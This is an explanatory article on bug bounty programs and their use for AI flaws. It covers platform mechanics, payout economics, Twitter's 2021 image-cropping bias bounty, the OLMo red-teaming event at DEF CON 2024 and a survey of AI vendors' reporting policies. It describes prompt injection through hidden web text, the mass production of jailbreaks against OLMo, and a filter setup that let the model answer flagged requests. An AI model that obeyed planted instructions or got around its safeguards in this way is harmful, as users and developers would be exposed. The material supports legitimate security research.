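# Bug bounty platforms and the security testing of AI systems

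## How a bug bounty platform works and who pays for it

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in its systems. A bug bounty platform is a company that hosts such programs for many organizations and handles the accounts, reports and payments. The outsiders are called researchers, hackers or finders. Netscape and Mozilla experimented with the idea in the 1990s and 2000s, Google and Meta made it well known in the early 2010s, and the US Department of Defense made it more respectable in 2016 with an event named Hack the Pentagon (Plantin and Hurel, 2025, *The platformization of cybersecurity*). The four large platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd in the United States and YesWeHack and Intigriti in Europe, all date from the 2010s.

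*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports that nine of the ten largest technology companies in the United States run bug bounty programs, as do Anthropic and OpenAI. The practice is rarer elsewhere, and more than 80% of the companies in the Global 500 ranking had no program in 2021.

A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) accepts reports under published rules but pays nothing; HackerOne offers a basic one for free. Both bounty programs and VDPs have a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw they accept reports about. Many also include a safe harbor, the organization's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. Public programs are open to anyone with an account, while private programs admit only researchers invited by the platform or the organization and usually require them to keep secrecy.

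Bug bounties originally focused on vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone break a system's security, for instance by reading another user's data. AI systems can also go wrong while their security holds, so the broader term "flaw" covers any condition or behavior that breaks a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other effects, including vulnerabilities. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions.

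These distinctions affect who gets paid. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* define a vulnerability as a software bug that lets an attacker act "in violation of an expressed security policy". A prompt injection that leaks a user's mail easily fits that definition, but a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text may not. A developer that wants jailbreak reports would therefore do well to include them explicitly in its scope.

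### From program page to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page makes a company's AI assistant hand over a user's saved messages. The company runs its bug bounty program on HackerOne.

The researcher starts from the program page, and the company decides nearly everything on it. HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2026) make the customer "solely responsible" for the scope, the reward amounts and the tools that researchers may use. HackerOne may help with the drafting, refuse to host a program it reasonably objects to, or suspend one that the customer leaves unattended.

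The researcher then submits a report with steps to reproduce the leak. At first, only the company's security team can read it. The company triages the report itself or pays the platform to do so. Triage means checking whether a report is valid, new and in scope, and how serious it is. In HackerOne's paid service, an AI agent first reviews each report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*. The agent can pass the report on for validation, ask for more information or, if its confidence is high enough, close the report. Uncertain cases go to a human analyst. An analyst who finds a report valid suggests a severity and an award and sends the report to the company.

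A platform paid to triage reports can reject one before the company has acted on it, but cannot accept one on the company's behalf, because the company may still change the severity and the outcome. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the internal handbook of a software company that uses the service, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation and to calculate the severity score themselves.

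A valid report can go unpaid if it is a duplicate, because normally only the first person to report a flaw earns the bounty. HackerOne's *Report States* also counts as duplicates any issues "previously known by the customer team", which a researcher cannot see from outside. HackerOne encourages companies to point to the original report or explain how they already knew. Being marked as a duplicate also affects a researcher's public reputation score on HackerOne. A resolved report adds 7 points, a duplicate of a resolved report adds 2, a report with no valid issue subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10.

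Severity ratings usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 on which scores of 9 and above count as critical. The company sets the final rating and decides whether to pay and how much. HackerOne collects the reward from the company in advance, checks the researcher's identity and tax documents, and screens for sanctions. Under its *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), it typically pays within ten business days of having both the information and the funds. The time from submission to bounty is typically about two weeks, according to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*.

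Customers do not always control reward payments. If a customer leaves HackerOne and does not validate a pending report within 30 days, HackerOne may release the reward based on its own interpretation of industry practice. HackerOne's *Other Services*, an older, undated set of terms, describes an optional service in which HackerOne chose the recipients and the amounts. In both cases, the customer has agreed to this by contract.

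The company also decides whether to fix a vulnerability. On Intigriti, a report can be closed as "accepted risk" if the customer acknowledges the vulnerability but will not fix it, for example because the impact is low or because it plans to retire the product.

The last step is publication, which does not always happen. In coordinated disclosure, the affected organizations are told first and the report is published at an agreed time. On HackerOne, the company chooses one of three settings. Under the usual one, according to HackerOne, either side may ask to publish a closed report, and a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if the company neither approves nor refuses. The second setting requires the company's approval, but a researcher who sends regular reminders and gets no response for 180 days may publish anyway, unless the program's policy forbids it. The third setting does not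 allow publication. A company can therefore block publication under any of the settings, and private programs default to non-disclosure. The *Post-Submission Guide* says program approval is "always required", which contradicts the 30-day default on the same page.

A researcher who disputes a decision can turn to HackerOne's mediation team, and must cooperate with it before pursuing other remedies. This internal team "helps resolve disputes", but HackerOne's terms give it no power to overrule a company. Under the terms, a researcher can bring a legal claim over a company's conduct only against that company, because HackerOne is not a party to the contract between them.

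Much of the labor falls to the company as well. Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 program managers at ten organizations between March 2022 and March 2023, nearly all of them customers of the four large platforms. They describe the platform as an "empty shell", a term from earlier research on teletherapy services. It supplies logistics and leaves its customers to make the program work, which takes four kinds of coordination:

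- Managers recruit good researchers and keep them interested, through social media, university visits, branded clothing and bonuses for clear reports.
- They cope with a mass of worthless reports, usually by buying triage, and then have to train the triage staff in their products.
- They find the employee who owns the faulty product and persuade that person to fix it. One manager who reported an unprotected internal document heard that it did not matter because "people don't have the link".
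- They negotiate the date of publication with the researcher.

The managers did not want the platform to do more. They liked dealing with researchers directly and wanted them to be loyal to the company's own brand, although one manager valued an "objective third party" when a conflict turned into harassment. Plantin and Hurel found some of their interviewees through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites, which probably tilts the sample toward satisfied customers. That weakens the finding about managers' satisfaction more than the finding about labor. The arguments over who must fix what, and how soon, happen inside the company, where the platform mostly can't see them.

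### Fees, costs and incentives

Platforms at first got part of their income from the bounties themselves. Fortune (2015) reported that HackerOne took a 20% cut of every bounty while Bugcrowd sold subscriptions, and HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2016) set the same 20% fee. The current terms refer instead to fees in each customer's order form. A listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a 12-month HackerOne subscription for $500,000, with a further charge once rewards pass the committed amount. This list price is poor evidence of what a typical customer pays, but better evidence is scarce because service agreements often keep fees confidential. Walshe had this problem when trying to work out what programs cost for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*.

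Walshe collected data from 212 HackerOne programs in December 2018 and January 2019 and found that the average program paid $230 a day in bounties (95% confidence interval $126 to $334), or about $84,000 a year. For that, a company could expect 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical. In a program's first five days, reports arrived at about 12.5 times the long-run rate. Walshe compared the yearly sum with the $65,133 it would cost to hire one more software engineer in London, and concluded that a program costs less than two engineers. The comparison favors bounties because it leaves out platform fees and the time of the company's own staff. Walshe also had no figure for how many vulnerabilities the engineers would have found or prevented.

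Walshe also surveyed 39 organizations and interviewed eight people who ran programs. On the whole, they recommended bounties and VDPs but complained about platform prices. One expected a platform to cost more than running the program alone, even counting the cost of handling invalid reports. Another blamed the business model, saying the platform's interest in making money "doesn't align a lot of what the programmes want to do".

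The difficulty for researchers is that the company whose systems they test is the platform's customer. A platform that pressed a customer to widen its scope, raise an award or publish an embarrassing report would risk losing the contract renewal. HackerOne's old 20% fee at least gave it a direct stake in larger bounties, and a subscription weakens that incentive. Platforms also have a reason to treat good researchers well, because they sell access to them. But the top 100 users on HackerOne had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 vulnerability reports in Walshe's data, so a platform has much stronger commercial reasons to keep them happy than to look after a newcomer with one disputed report.

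The same arrangement limits what the public can learn from a program. A public statement is a credible signal when making or breaking it means giving something up, so observers can learn something about whoever makes it. A paid, open invitation to attack one's own systems looks like such a signal, and some of Walshe's respondents said their programs reassured customers. Another respondent called bounties "security theatre". Both views can be right, because the company chooses the scope, the rewards and the disclosure setting, which determine how much it gives up.

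### What a researcher can expect to earn

A researcher normally works first and gets paid later, if at all. The expected gain from a piece of work is

expected gain = (chance of a valid finding × chance of being first × chance that it is in scope) × reward − cost of the work

where each chance assumes that the report has passed the test before it. The numbers below are invented. A researcher spends 40 hours on an AI assistant, values each hour at $50 and hopes for a $10,000 reward. In one case the scope clearly covers prompt injection. In the other it speaks only of "security issues", and the researcher cannot tell whether the company will accept the report.

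| Invented example | Clear scope | Unclear scope |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a valid finding | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being first | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that it is in scope | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of payment | 38% | 20% |
| Expected payment | $3,800 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the work | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected gain | $1,800 | $0 |

The vague wording eliminates the whole gain, though the reward and the researcher's skill are the same. The company would have to offer $19,000 to make the work equally attractive without clarifying the scope. Legal risk makes the work less attractive, which is why researchers care about safe harbors. The calculation also leaves out what a researcher learns and any standing gained on the platform, which matter to many: Walshe found only a weak relation between a program's average bounty and the number of reports it received.

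Actual rewards in Walshe's data were mostly far below $10,000. Among the 3,000 most recent public reports on HackerOne, the average reward was $7,924 for a critical vulnerability, $2,610 for a high-severity one, $786 for a medium one and $225 for a low one. With the clear-scope odds and the same $50 an hour, the average medium payment covers about six hours of work. One of Walshe's respondents, who had worked as a researcher, compared bug bounty hunting to gambling.

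To measure how many researchers stay active, Walshe's thesis used the public records of 6,813 people on Bugcrowd who had each submitted at least one valid report, and modelled them as moving between searching, submitting and inactivity. Among researchers who reported more than once, 95% of gaps between reports were shorter than 289 days, so Walshe counted anyone who had gone longer than that without reporting as having left. By that measure, 2,610 researchers had left, about 38%, and the share rose to 64% among the oldest accounts. Only around 5% of all Bugcrowd accounts appeared ever to have taken part in a public program. Walshe concluded that long-term participation is not viable for most researchers.

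The records support only the narrower claim that most people do not stay. They do not include earnings, and some people who left may have found a job or moved to private programs, which the data do not cover. The income figures in the thesis come from a 2020 HackerOne survey of more than 3,150 users. In that survey, 22% described bounties as full-time work, and a majority made less than $20,000 a year. Because HackerOne surveyed its own users, it probably missed people who had given up.

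### When a program pays off for the company

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* approaches the bargain from the company's side, with a mathematical model in place of data. One company has one undiscovered vulnerability. It first announces a reward, or decides to offer none. Then the company and a crowd of outsiders all choose how much effort to put into the search, and whoever finds the vulnerability first wins. The chance that any one party wins is its share of the total effort:

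chance of being first = own effort ÷ (everyone's effort combined + difficulty)

The difficulty term allows for the possibility that nobody finds a vulnerability. Outsiders differ in how much they could gain from misusing one, for example by selling it or attacking the company with it, so they respond differently to a bounty. Some would gain so little from misuse that they search only because of the bounty. Others would attack if there were no program, but prefer the bounty when there is one. A third group would gain more from misuse than from the reward, and attacks regardless.

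A program can help the company in two ways. Outsiders take over part of the search for vulnerabilities, which helps most when the company is bad at finding them itself. The bounty also gives would-be attackers a reason to report vulnerabilities rather than sell or exploit them. As a hypothetical example, if someone could sell a vulnerability for $5,000 and its misuse would cost the company $100,000, a $6,000 bounty leaves both better off. With enough people like this, a program is worthwhile even for a company whose own engineers are better than outsiders at finding vulnerabilities. Because of this second benefit, the paper argues, bounties keep their value as AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos improve companies' own searches.

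A bigger crowd does not always benefit the company. Everyone gets the same reward, so one high enough to tempt a likely attacker also draws more people who were never a threat, and the company must pay them when they win. The company therefore offers less, and fails to win over some attackers it could have afforded to. Security still improves in the model whenever a company offers a program that pays for itself, even though the remaining attackers sometimes try harder. The company's reward is never higher than would be best for society as a whole, and is often lower.

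These results depend on strong assumptions. There is a single vulnerability, and all parties know each other's costs. The platform is not a player, so the model cannot show how the platform's fees or triage affect the bargain. The model also assumes that the company bears the entire loss from misuse, which is roughly right for a stolen customer database but not for a jailbreak that helps someone harm a stranger. The developer would bear only part of that harm, so the gap between what a report is worth to the developer and what it is worth to everyone else should be wider than in the model.

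The paper extends the model to two measures that platforms and researchers often favor. The first is a penalty for duplicate and invalid reports, like the points HackerOne deducts. It saves the company time checking reports, but researchers then spend more time on validation and less on searching. This can leave a company worse off if it relies on researchers' skill and receives few duplicates. The second is technology for handling such reports faster, which helps whenever it is cheap enough. This matters more now that AI tools have made reports easy to write.

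The other rule is the safe harbor. The model's least expected result is that a safe harbor can lower the company's payoff. It does help the company in some ways, because honest researchers search harder when they fear no lawsuit, and the company can offer smaller bounties when reporting a vulnerability is legally safer than misusing it. But a company can seldom tell whether someone probing its systems is a researcher or an attacker. If the promise is so broad that it lowers the legal risk for both, attackers search harder too, and the saving on bounties shrinks or disappears. The safe harbor then benefits only a company that is itself quite poor at finding vulnerabilities.

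This argument is more about how safe harbors are drafted than against having them, and the paper notes that a well-designed one can benefit both the company and the researchers. Meta warns researchers that they may lose the protection if they access another person's data. Amazon requires researchers to create accounts and mark their test traffic. An attacker must then either send unmarked traffic, which Amazon can detect and block, or set up a false account and risk leaving a trail.

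## Two early bounties for AI flaws: Twitter in 2021 and DEF CON in 2024

Bounties for AI flaws began as a proposal in 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", which would pay outsiders for finding unfair or unsafe behavior. At the time, outsiders had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Journalists, civil society groups and users complaining on social media had exposed many of the known cases. Brundage and colleagues thought some of these people might report problems directly to the developer if it were willing to listen and pay.

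Brundage and colleagues had modest expectations for AI bounties. They warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance, and that a poorly specified bounty could draw talented people into the wrong work. Developers would also have to work out how to price different problems, evaluate submissions and disclose findings in good time. The analogy with security was imperfect too, because some AI flaws have no ready fix. Brundage and colleagues argued that a developer might still pay for reports of such flaws, since accurate documentation itself helps users.

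### Twitter's bias bounty

In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted on Twitter that the site's image previews favored his face over a Black colleague's. Other users began testing the preview software with their own pictures. The software used a saliency model, a machine learning model trained on records of where people look in a picture. The model scored each point in an image, and the software cropped the preview around the highest-scoring point.

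Twitter's machine learning ethics team confirmed that the model favored women over men and white people over Black people, and published its results in May 2021. Twitter also began showing standard-shaped photos on phones without cropping them. That summer, the team held a contest for outsiders to find what it had missed. It had about four weeks to organize the contest, which ran from July 30 to August 6 alongside DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas.

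Entrants received the model and the cropping code and had one week to demonstrate a harm that went substantially beyond Twitter's own study. They had to submit code that reproduced the harm, an explanation of why it mattered and a suggested score. The prizes were $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for third, plus $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalizable entry.

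The scoring rubric was the hardest part to design, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, because it had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover many kinds of harm. Entries earned base points for the kind of harm they showed. Unintentional harms, which arise from ordinary pictures, earned more than those that require a doctored picture, and stereotyping earned more than damage to someone's reputation. The score also depended on how severe the harm was, how many people it affected, how likely it was or how easily someone could cause it, and the quality of the argument and evidence.

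One contestant's self-assessment shows the arithmetic. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested the model on photographs of household objects from families with different incomes, and found that it favored cheap rooms but expensive objects. Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for reputational harm, then multiplied the total by the sum of five factors:

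(20 + 15 + 20 + 8) × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 63 × 6.3 = 396.9

On this reading of the rubric, entrants could raise their scores by claiming more kinds of harm. The 8 points for reputational harm added about 50 to the final score, whereas raising the justification factor from 1.0 to 1.5 would have added only about 32. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so outsiders cannot check whether the judges calculated them this way.

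The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an advocacy organization that studied bug bounties as a way to find algorithmic harms, objected to the extra points for the number of people affected. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that the extra points discouraged work on harms to small groups such as trans people. Lowering that factor from 1.3 to 1.0 in Verő's calculation would have removed about 19 points, or 5% of the total. That would put such work at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than leaving out a whole category of harm.

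More than 30 entries arrived, most of them in the last hours, and Twitter's team had less than 48 hours to grade them. Four judges then chose the winners. Three came from outside the company: Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, who had co-written the 2020 proposal; Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation; and Patrick Hall of an AI law firm. The fourth, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security. The team felt strongly about some entries that had scored too low to win, so it improvised a category of honorable mentions.

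Bogdan Kulynych of EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, won first prize. Kulynych generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to compare nearly identical faces that differed in apparent age, weight or skin tone. The model ranked young, slim, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces higher. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people with white hair, and that it ranked English text above Arabic script in memes and lighter-skinned emojis above darker ones.

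HackerOne's role was mostly administrative. Entrants needed a HackerOne account, submitted their work through its site and received their prizes through it (Twitter, 2021). Twitter wrote the rubric and, with its judges, decided what counted as a harm. It also kept the contest separate from its regular security bounty on HackerOne, where any bias report would be closed as "Not Applicable". The publication rules were unusually generous for a bounty. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that entrants could publish their findings after a set time without asking Twitter's permission.

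Critics thought Twitter had got a bargain. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, put the prize money at about two weeks of a software engineer's wages, although a member of Twitter's team had said that it would have taken Twitter a year to find all these biases itself. About 25 entrants got no money, and the users whose complaints had started the inquiry got none either. The average prize of $1,400 was not low for a security bounty, since it fell between Walshe's averages for medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities. But a normal bounty program pays for every valid new report, while Twitter had capped its total at $7,000.

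Kayser-Bril also pointed out that the cropping algorithm was less important than the ones that ordered users' timelines or matched them with ads. Its code was already public, and Twitter was already phasing it out. The contest was therefore fairly weak as a credible signal, because Twitter had little left to hide about the system it chose. Twitter still got some bad publicity. NBC News ran the headline "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic", which might well discourage another company from holding a similar contest.

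### OLMo at DEF CON

Three years later, DEF CON hosted a bounty for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organizers of the event, Generative Red Team 2, had deliberately written documentation with claims that no model could meet. On August 9, 2024, they jokingly told a packed room that the hackers there would fail to find flaws. Over the next two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024).

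The event defined a flaw as unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Testers can't show such a flaw unless the developer has stated what the model is meant to do, so the organizers wrote a new model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, while a separate filter called WildGuard would block harmful ones. A successful report had to show that a problem was significant, provide evidence for it and identify the part of the model card that it contradicted.

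Participants submitted reports and exchanged messages with the judges through Bugcrowd. Most tested OLMo through Crucible, an interface from the security startup Dreadnode. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports on site. In Twitter's contest, HackerOne had likewise provided the platform and left the judging to the developer's side.

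The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic problem. This annoyed people used to security bounties. One security engineer submitted a series of single prompts that got harmful answers out of the model, and was frustrated when the panel would not accept them.

The panel responded with two levels of reward on the first day, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants soon realized that they could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. Brundage and colleagues had worried about this sort of perverse incentive. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks and required proof of a more general failure for the $500 reward.

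The engineer was frustrated again, but kept talking to the panel and learned to build stronger cases, which earned two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. With the smaller bounties, the engineer earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments, so they recommend keeping some reward for single examples but limiting it.

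Deciding whether an answer was harmful could also be difficult. Some requests were dangerous or innocent depending on why the user was asking, and some material was illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. The panel sometimes needed legal experts, or had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. While reviewing reports, it also discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse, but OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not have known this. Many reports therefore described a weakness in this setup that might not exist in another product using the same model.

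In another accepted report, a policy researcher pointed out that the model card's broad promise seemed to cover legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or made up. The panel changed the model card to say that the model was not suitable for legal advice.

That change was useful, because lawyers had already submitted court papers containing cases invented by chatbots. But it also shows that when a developer's own documentation defines what counts as a flaw, the developer can resolve a report by promising less and leaving the model as it is. A company that wants fewer reports can promise less from the start. OLMo's organizers had no such motive, since they wanted a large target. After winning Twitter's prize, Kulynych had said that much harmful technology does its harm by design. A bounty that pays only for departures from the design will miss such harms.

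### How much evidence a flaw needs

In ordinary security work, one successful attack is usually enough to prove a flaw. If a researcher can read another user's mail even once, the protection has failed. Language models are harder to judge because the same prompt can produce different answers. Twitter's model always cropped the same picture the same way, but its errors varied from picture to picture. A single bad output shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether it happens more often than the developer has said to expect.

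A report of a systematic flaw therefore needs a stated policy, a sample and a rate. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the company's study from before the contest, had all three. Its policy was that when a picture showed one person from each of two groups, the crop should favor each group about equally often. The researchers tested 10,000 random side-by-side pairings of celebrity photographs for each pair of groups. The model favored white women over Black men in 63.5% of cases, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. An earlier test by a Twitter user had only 92 trials, which gives a margin of about ten points, too wide to detect a small bias reliably.

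The rate also depended on how the researchers ran the test. When they scored each photograph separately instead of placing two side by side, the model's preference for white men over Black men reversed. A report should therefore describe the procedure in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

Sample size matters just as much. In an invented example, a developer promises that its safeguard will fail on no more than 10% of a defined set of harmful requests. One researcher tries 10 requests chosen at random from the set and gets 3 failures. Another tries 100 and gets 30. Both observe a 30% failure rate, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 7% to 65% for the first researcher and 21% to 40% for the second, so only the second interval lies entirely above the promised limit.

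If the safeguard fails at exactly the permitted rate of 10%, the chances of zero, one and two failures in 10 trials are 34.9%, 38.7% and 19.4%. That leaves a 7% chance of three or more, so the first researcher may have been unlucky with a safeguard whose failure rate is within the promised limit. The table gives the same calculation for other promised rates.

| Permitted failure rate | Chance of 3 or more failures in 10 | Chance of 30 or more failures in 100 |
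|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 32% | 1% |
| 25% | 47% | 15% |

Three failures in 10 trials are a good reason to run more. Thirty in 100 are convincing evidence that the developer has broken a promise to keep the failure rate to 10% or less, strong evidence against a promise of 20%, and only weak evidence against a promise of 25%. If the developer stated no limit, neither result can show a breach, although both might still be worth knowing about.

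These figures also assume that the researcher reports every trial. Someone who tests 20 topics with 10 requests each has about a 77% chance of finding at least one topic with three or more failures, even if the true failure rate is 10% for every topic. If the researcher reports only that topic, the result looks much stronger than it is. The OLMo organizers dealt with this by recording every prompt and answer, so the panel could see the attempts that did not work. Spot checks found reports whose claims did not match the data.

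The contents of the sample also matter. Running one jailbreak 100 times measures how reliable that jailbreak is, while trying 100 different requests from a defined set measures how well the safeguard handles the set. The second test is closer to what the OLMo panel wanted for a $500 bounty.

There is still a good case for taking some single jailbreaks seriously. An attacker can keep trying, and a prompt that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. For a request that could help someone build a weapon, one success may be enough. A developer could reasonably promise that its model will never answer such a request, and a single verified answer would then prove a breach. The right threshold depends on the harm, and developers should announce it before researchers start work. OpenAI, for example, later required that a behavior be reproducible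 at least 50% of the time.

The OLMo panel left most of the trials to participants, who said their tools were too limited to run them. A developer can usually repeat a prompt 100 times far more cheaply than an outsider can, so it makes sense for a program to pay a modest amount for a promising example and let the company measure the rate. The researcher must then trust the company's measurement, unless the platform or someone else can check it.

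### After the contests

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, had hoped to make the contest an ongoing program, and Twitter said it would use the rubric in its internal risk assessments. But the company, now called X, has held no more public bias bounties, according to Kucenko and colleagues. They searched for such programs in November 2024 and found five, all contests with a time limit. No other company had run one on its own AI system, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. The search covered only material in English, so it may have missed some.

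Some of the people behind Twitter's contest started a nonprofit called Bias Buccaneers, which announced a $16,000 contest in 2022, but Kucenko and colleagues could find no results and its website was down. Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that ran several contests from 2024. That year, the US Department of Defense also held a $24,000 contest, with Bugcrowd's help, to find bias in a language model. It had announced a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues found no trace of it.

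The DEF CON event was planned as a two-day trial. Besides the change on legal advice, it gave OLMo's developers jailbreaks they had not accounted for, which they could use to improve later versions of the model and its filter. The organizers also wanted to test a proposed system of coordinated disclosure for AI flaws, which later work on flaw reporting, such as *FLARE-AI* (2026), cites. That same month, Anthropic announced that it was expanding its own bounty program for model safety.

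## What 264 AI vendors accept reports about

Contests like Twitter's and OLMo's end within about a week. At other times, a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product has to rely on the vendor's standing policy, if there is one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 96 of 264 AI vendors (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

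### The sample and the coding

Gartner, a market research firm, publishes lists of AI products that companies consult when deciding what to buy. Piao and colleagues combined the vendors in nine of its categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms, into a list of 264 companies. The list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and many lesser-known firms, but not companies that merely put a chatbot on their website.

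The researchers looked for each company's policy on HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, through search engines and on the company's own site. They also searched a database of security.txt files, which websites use to tell outsiders where to send reports. They found 168 policies and classed them as bounty programs, VDPs or, where there was only an address with a few lines of text, security contacts.

They then divided the policies into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor, by extending a scheme Walshe had helped develop. They ran a keyword search on the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws and found 422 passages. Two authors independently coded 100 of these and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One author coded the rest. The team also used archived pages and the platforms' change logs to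 trace 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025.

About 40% of the vendors ran bounty programs, 16% ran VDPs and another 21 vendors had only a security contact. Of the roughly 105 vendors with bounty programs, 35 ran their own, and 10 had private programs whose scope outsiders could not see. Platforms therefore probably host 60 to 70 of them. Model providers were the most open, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, perhaps because their products are harder for outsiders to reach and attack.

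The study's main limitation is that it covers what vendors publish, which can differ from what they do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues also could not examine private programs or measure companies' internal testing. They may have missed some reporting channels, although a researcher trying to report a flaw might well miss the same ones.

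### What the policies accept and exclude

The 48 policies contained 140 statements about particular kinds of AI flaw, of which 94 accepted reports of the flaw and 46 excluded them. The table shows the most informative kinds. Its counts are more reliable than the percentages in the paper's text, some of which are inconsistent with each other.

| Kind of flaw | What it means | Accepted | Excluded |
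|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Reading data that belongs to someone else | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | Doing something without the required permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | Copying a model or its parameters | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | Planting bad examples in training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Planting instructions in text the system reads | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | Producing dangerous, offensive or unsafe content | 10 | 12 |
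| Jailbreaking | Getting around a model's safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | Producing false or invented answers | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of AI flaws that break a familiar security rule. When a policy described a flaw by the protection it broke, such as control over who can read data, the vendor accepted it in 29 of 32 cases. Vendors also tended to accept reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens their own intellectual property. They accepted flaws in what a model generates or reveals in 25 cases and excluded them in 25.

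The figures for harmful output are hard to interpret because the category includes both text that is dangerous or offensive in itself and output that becomes dangerous when another program uses it without checking it. The second is a conventional security problem. Glean, which makes workplace search software, accepts reports about "insecure output handling", for example. So the 10 acceptances probably overstate how many vendors want reports about harmful text.

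Only 11 of the 264 vendors took any position on jailbreaks. A researcher would have to guess the positions of the other 253, and that uncertainty can make the work not worth doing, as in the invented example of the $10,000 reward.

Piao and colleagues found only 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. No program offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

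### Three kinds of vendor

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. One profile, proactive, covered the 46 vendors that told researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and often supplied examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, simply added AI products or flaws to their ordinary rules. The remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent at least some AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

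The largest group, 115 vendors, said nothing about AI. Of these, 49 had their policies on a bug bounty platform. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added common language model flaws to the categories that researchers choose from when they submit a report, but each customer still decides what is in scope. A researcher can therefore label a report "prompt injection" and send it to a company that has never said whether it accepts such reports.

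The third profile, "restrictive", contains 103 vendors, but the label suits few of them. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports, including Tripadvisor and Nubank, a Brazilian bank that described its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 had no reporting channel for anything. A company that has considered AI flaws and rejected them differs from a start-up that has never published a security address, and the start-up's problem is much easier to fix. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused add up to 53, not 48.

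Vendors that mention AI flaws tend to have better policies in general. About 65% of them commit to a response time, compared with 31% of the others, and 67% include a safe harbor, compared with 18%. These differences probably come more from larger and more experienced security teams than from any effect of AI.

### The gap between policies and recorded incidents

To see whether vendors' policies cover the problems that occur, Piao and colleagues linked about 320 incidents up to December 2024 to vendors in their sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Security attacks and failures of capability or robustness together made up 29%, and privacy breaches 11%.

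This comparison has a strong bias. A chatbot's racist remark makes a good news story, while a company may quietly fix a data leak or never notice it. The database also counts all incidents equally, regardless of severity. The low share of thefts and leaks might even mean that security bounties work.

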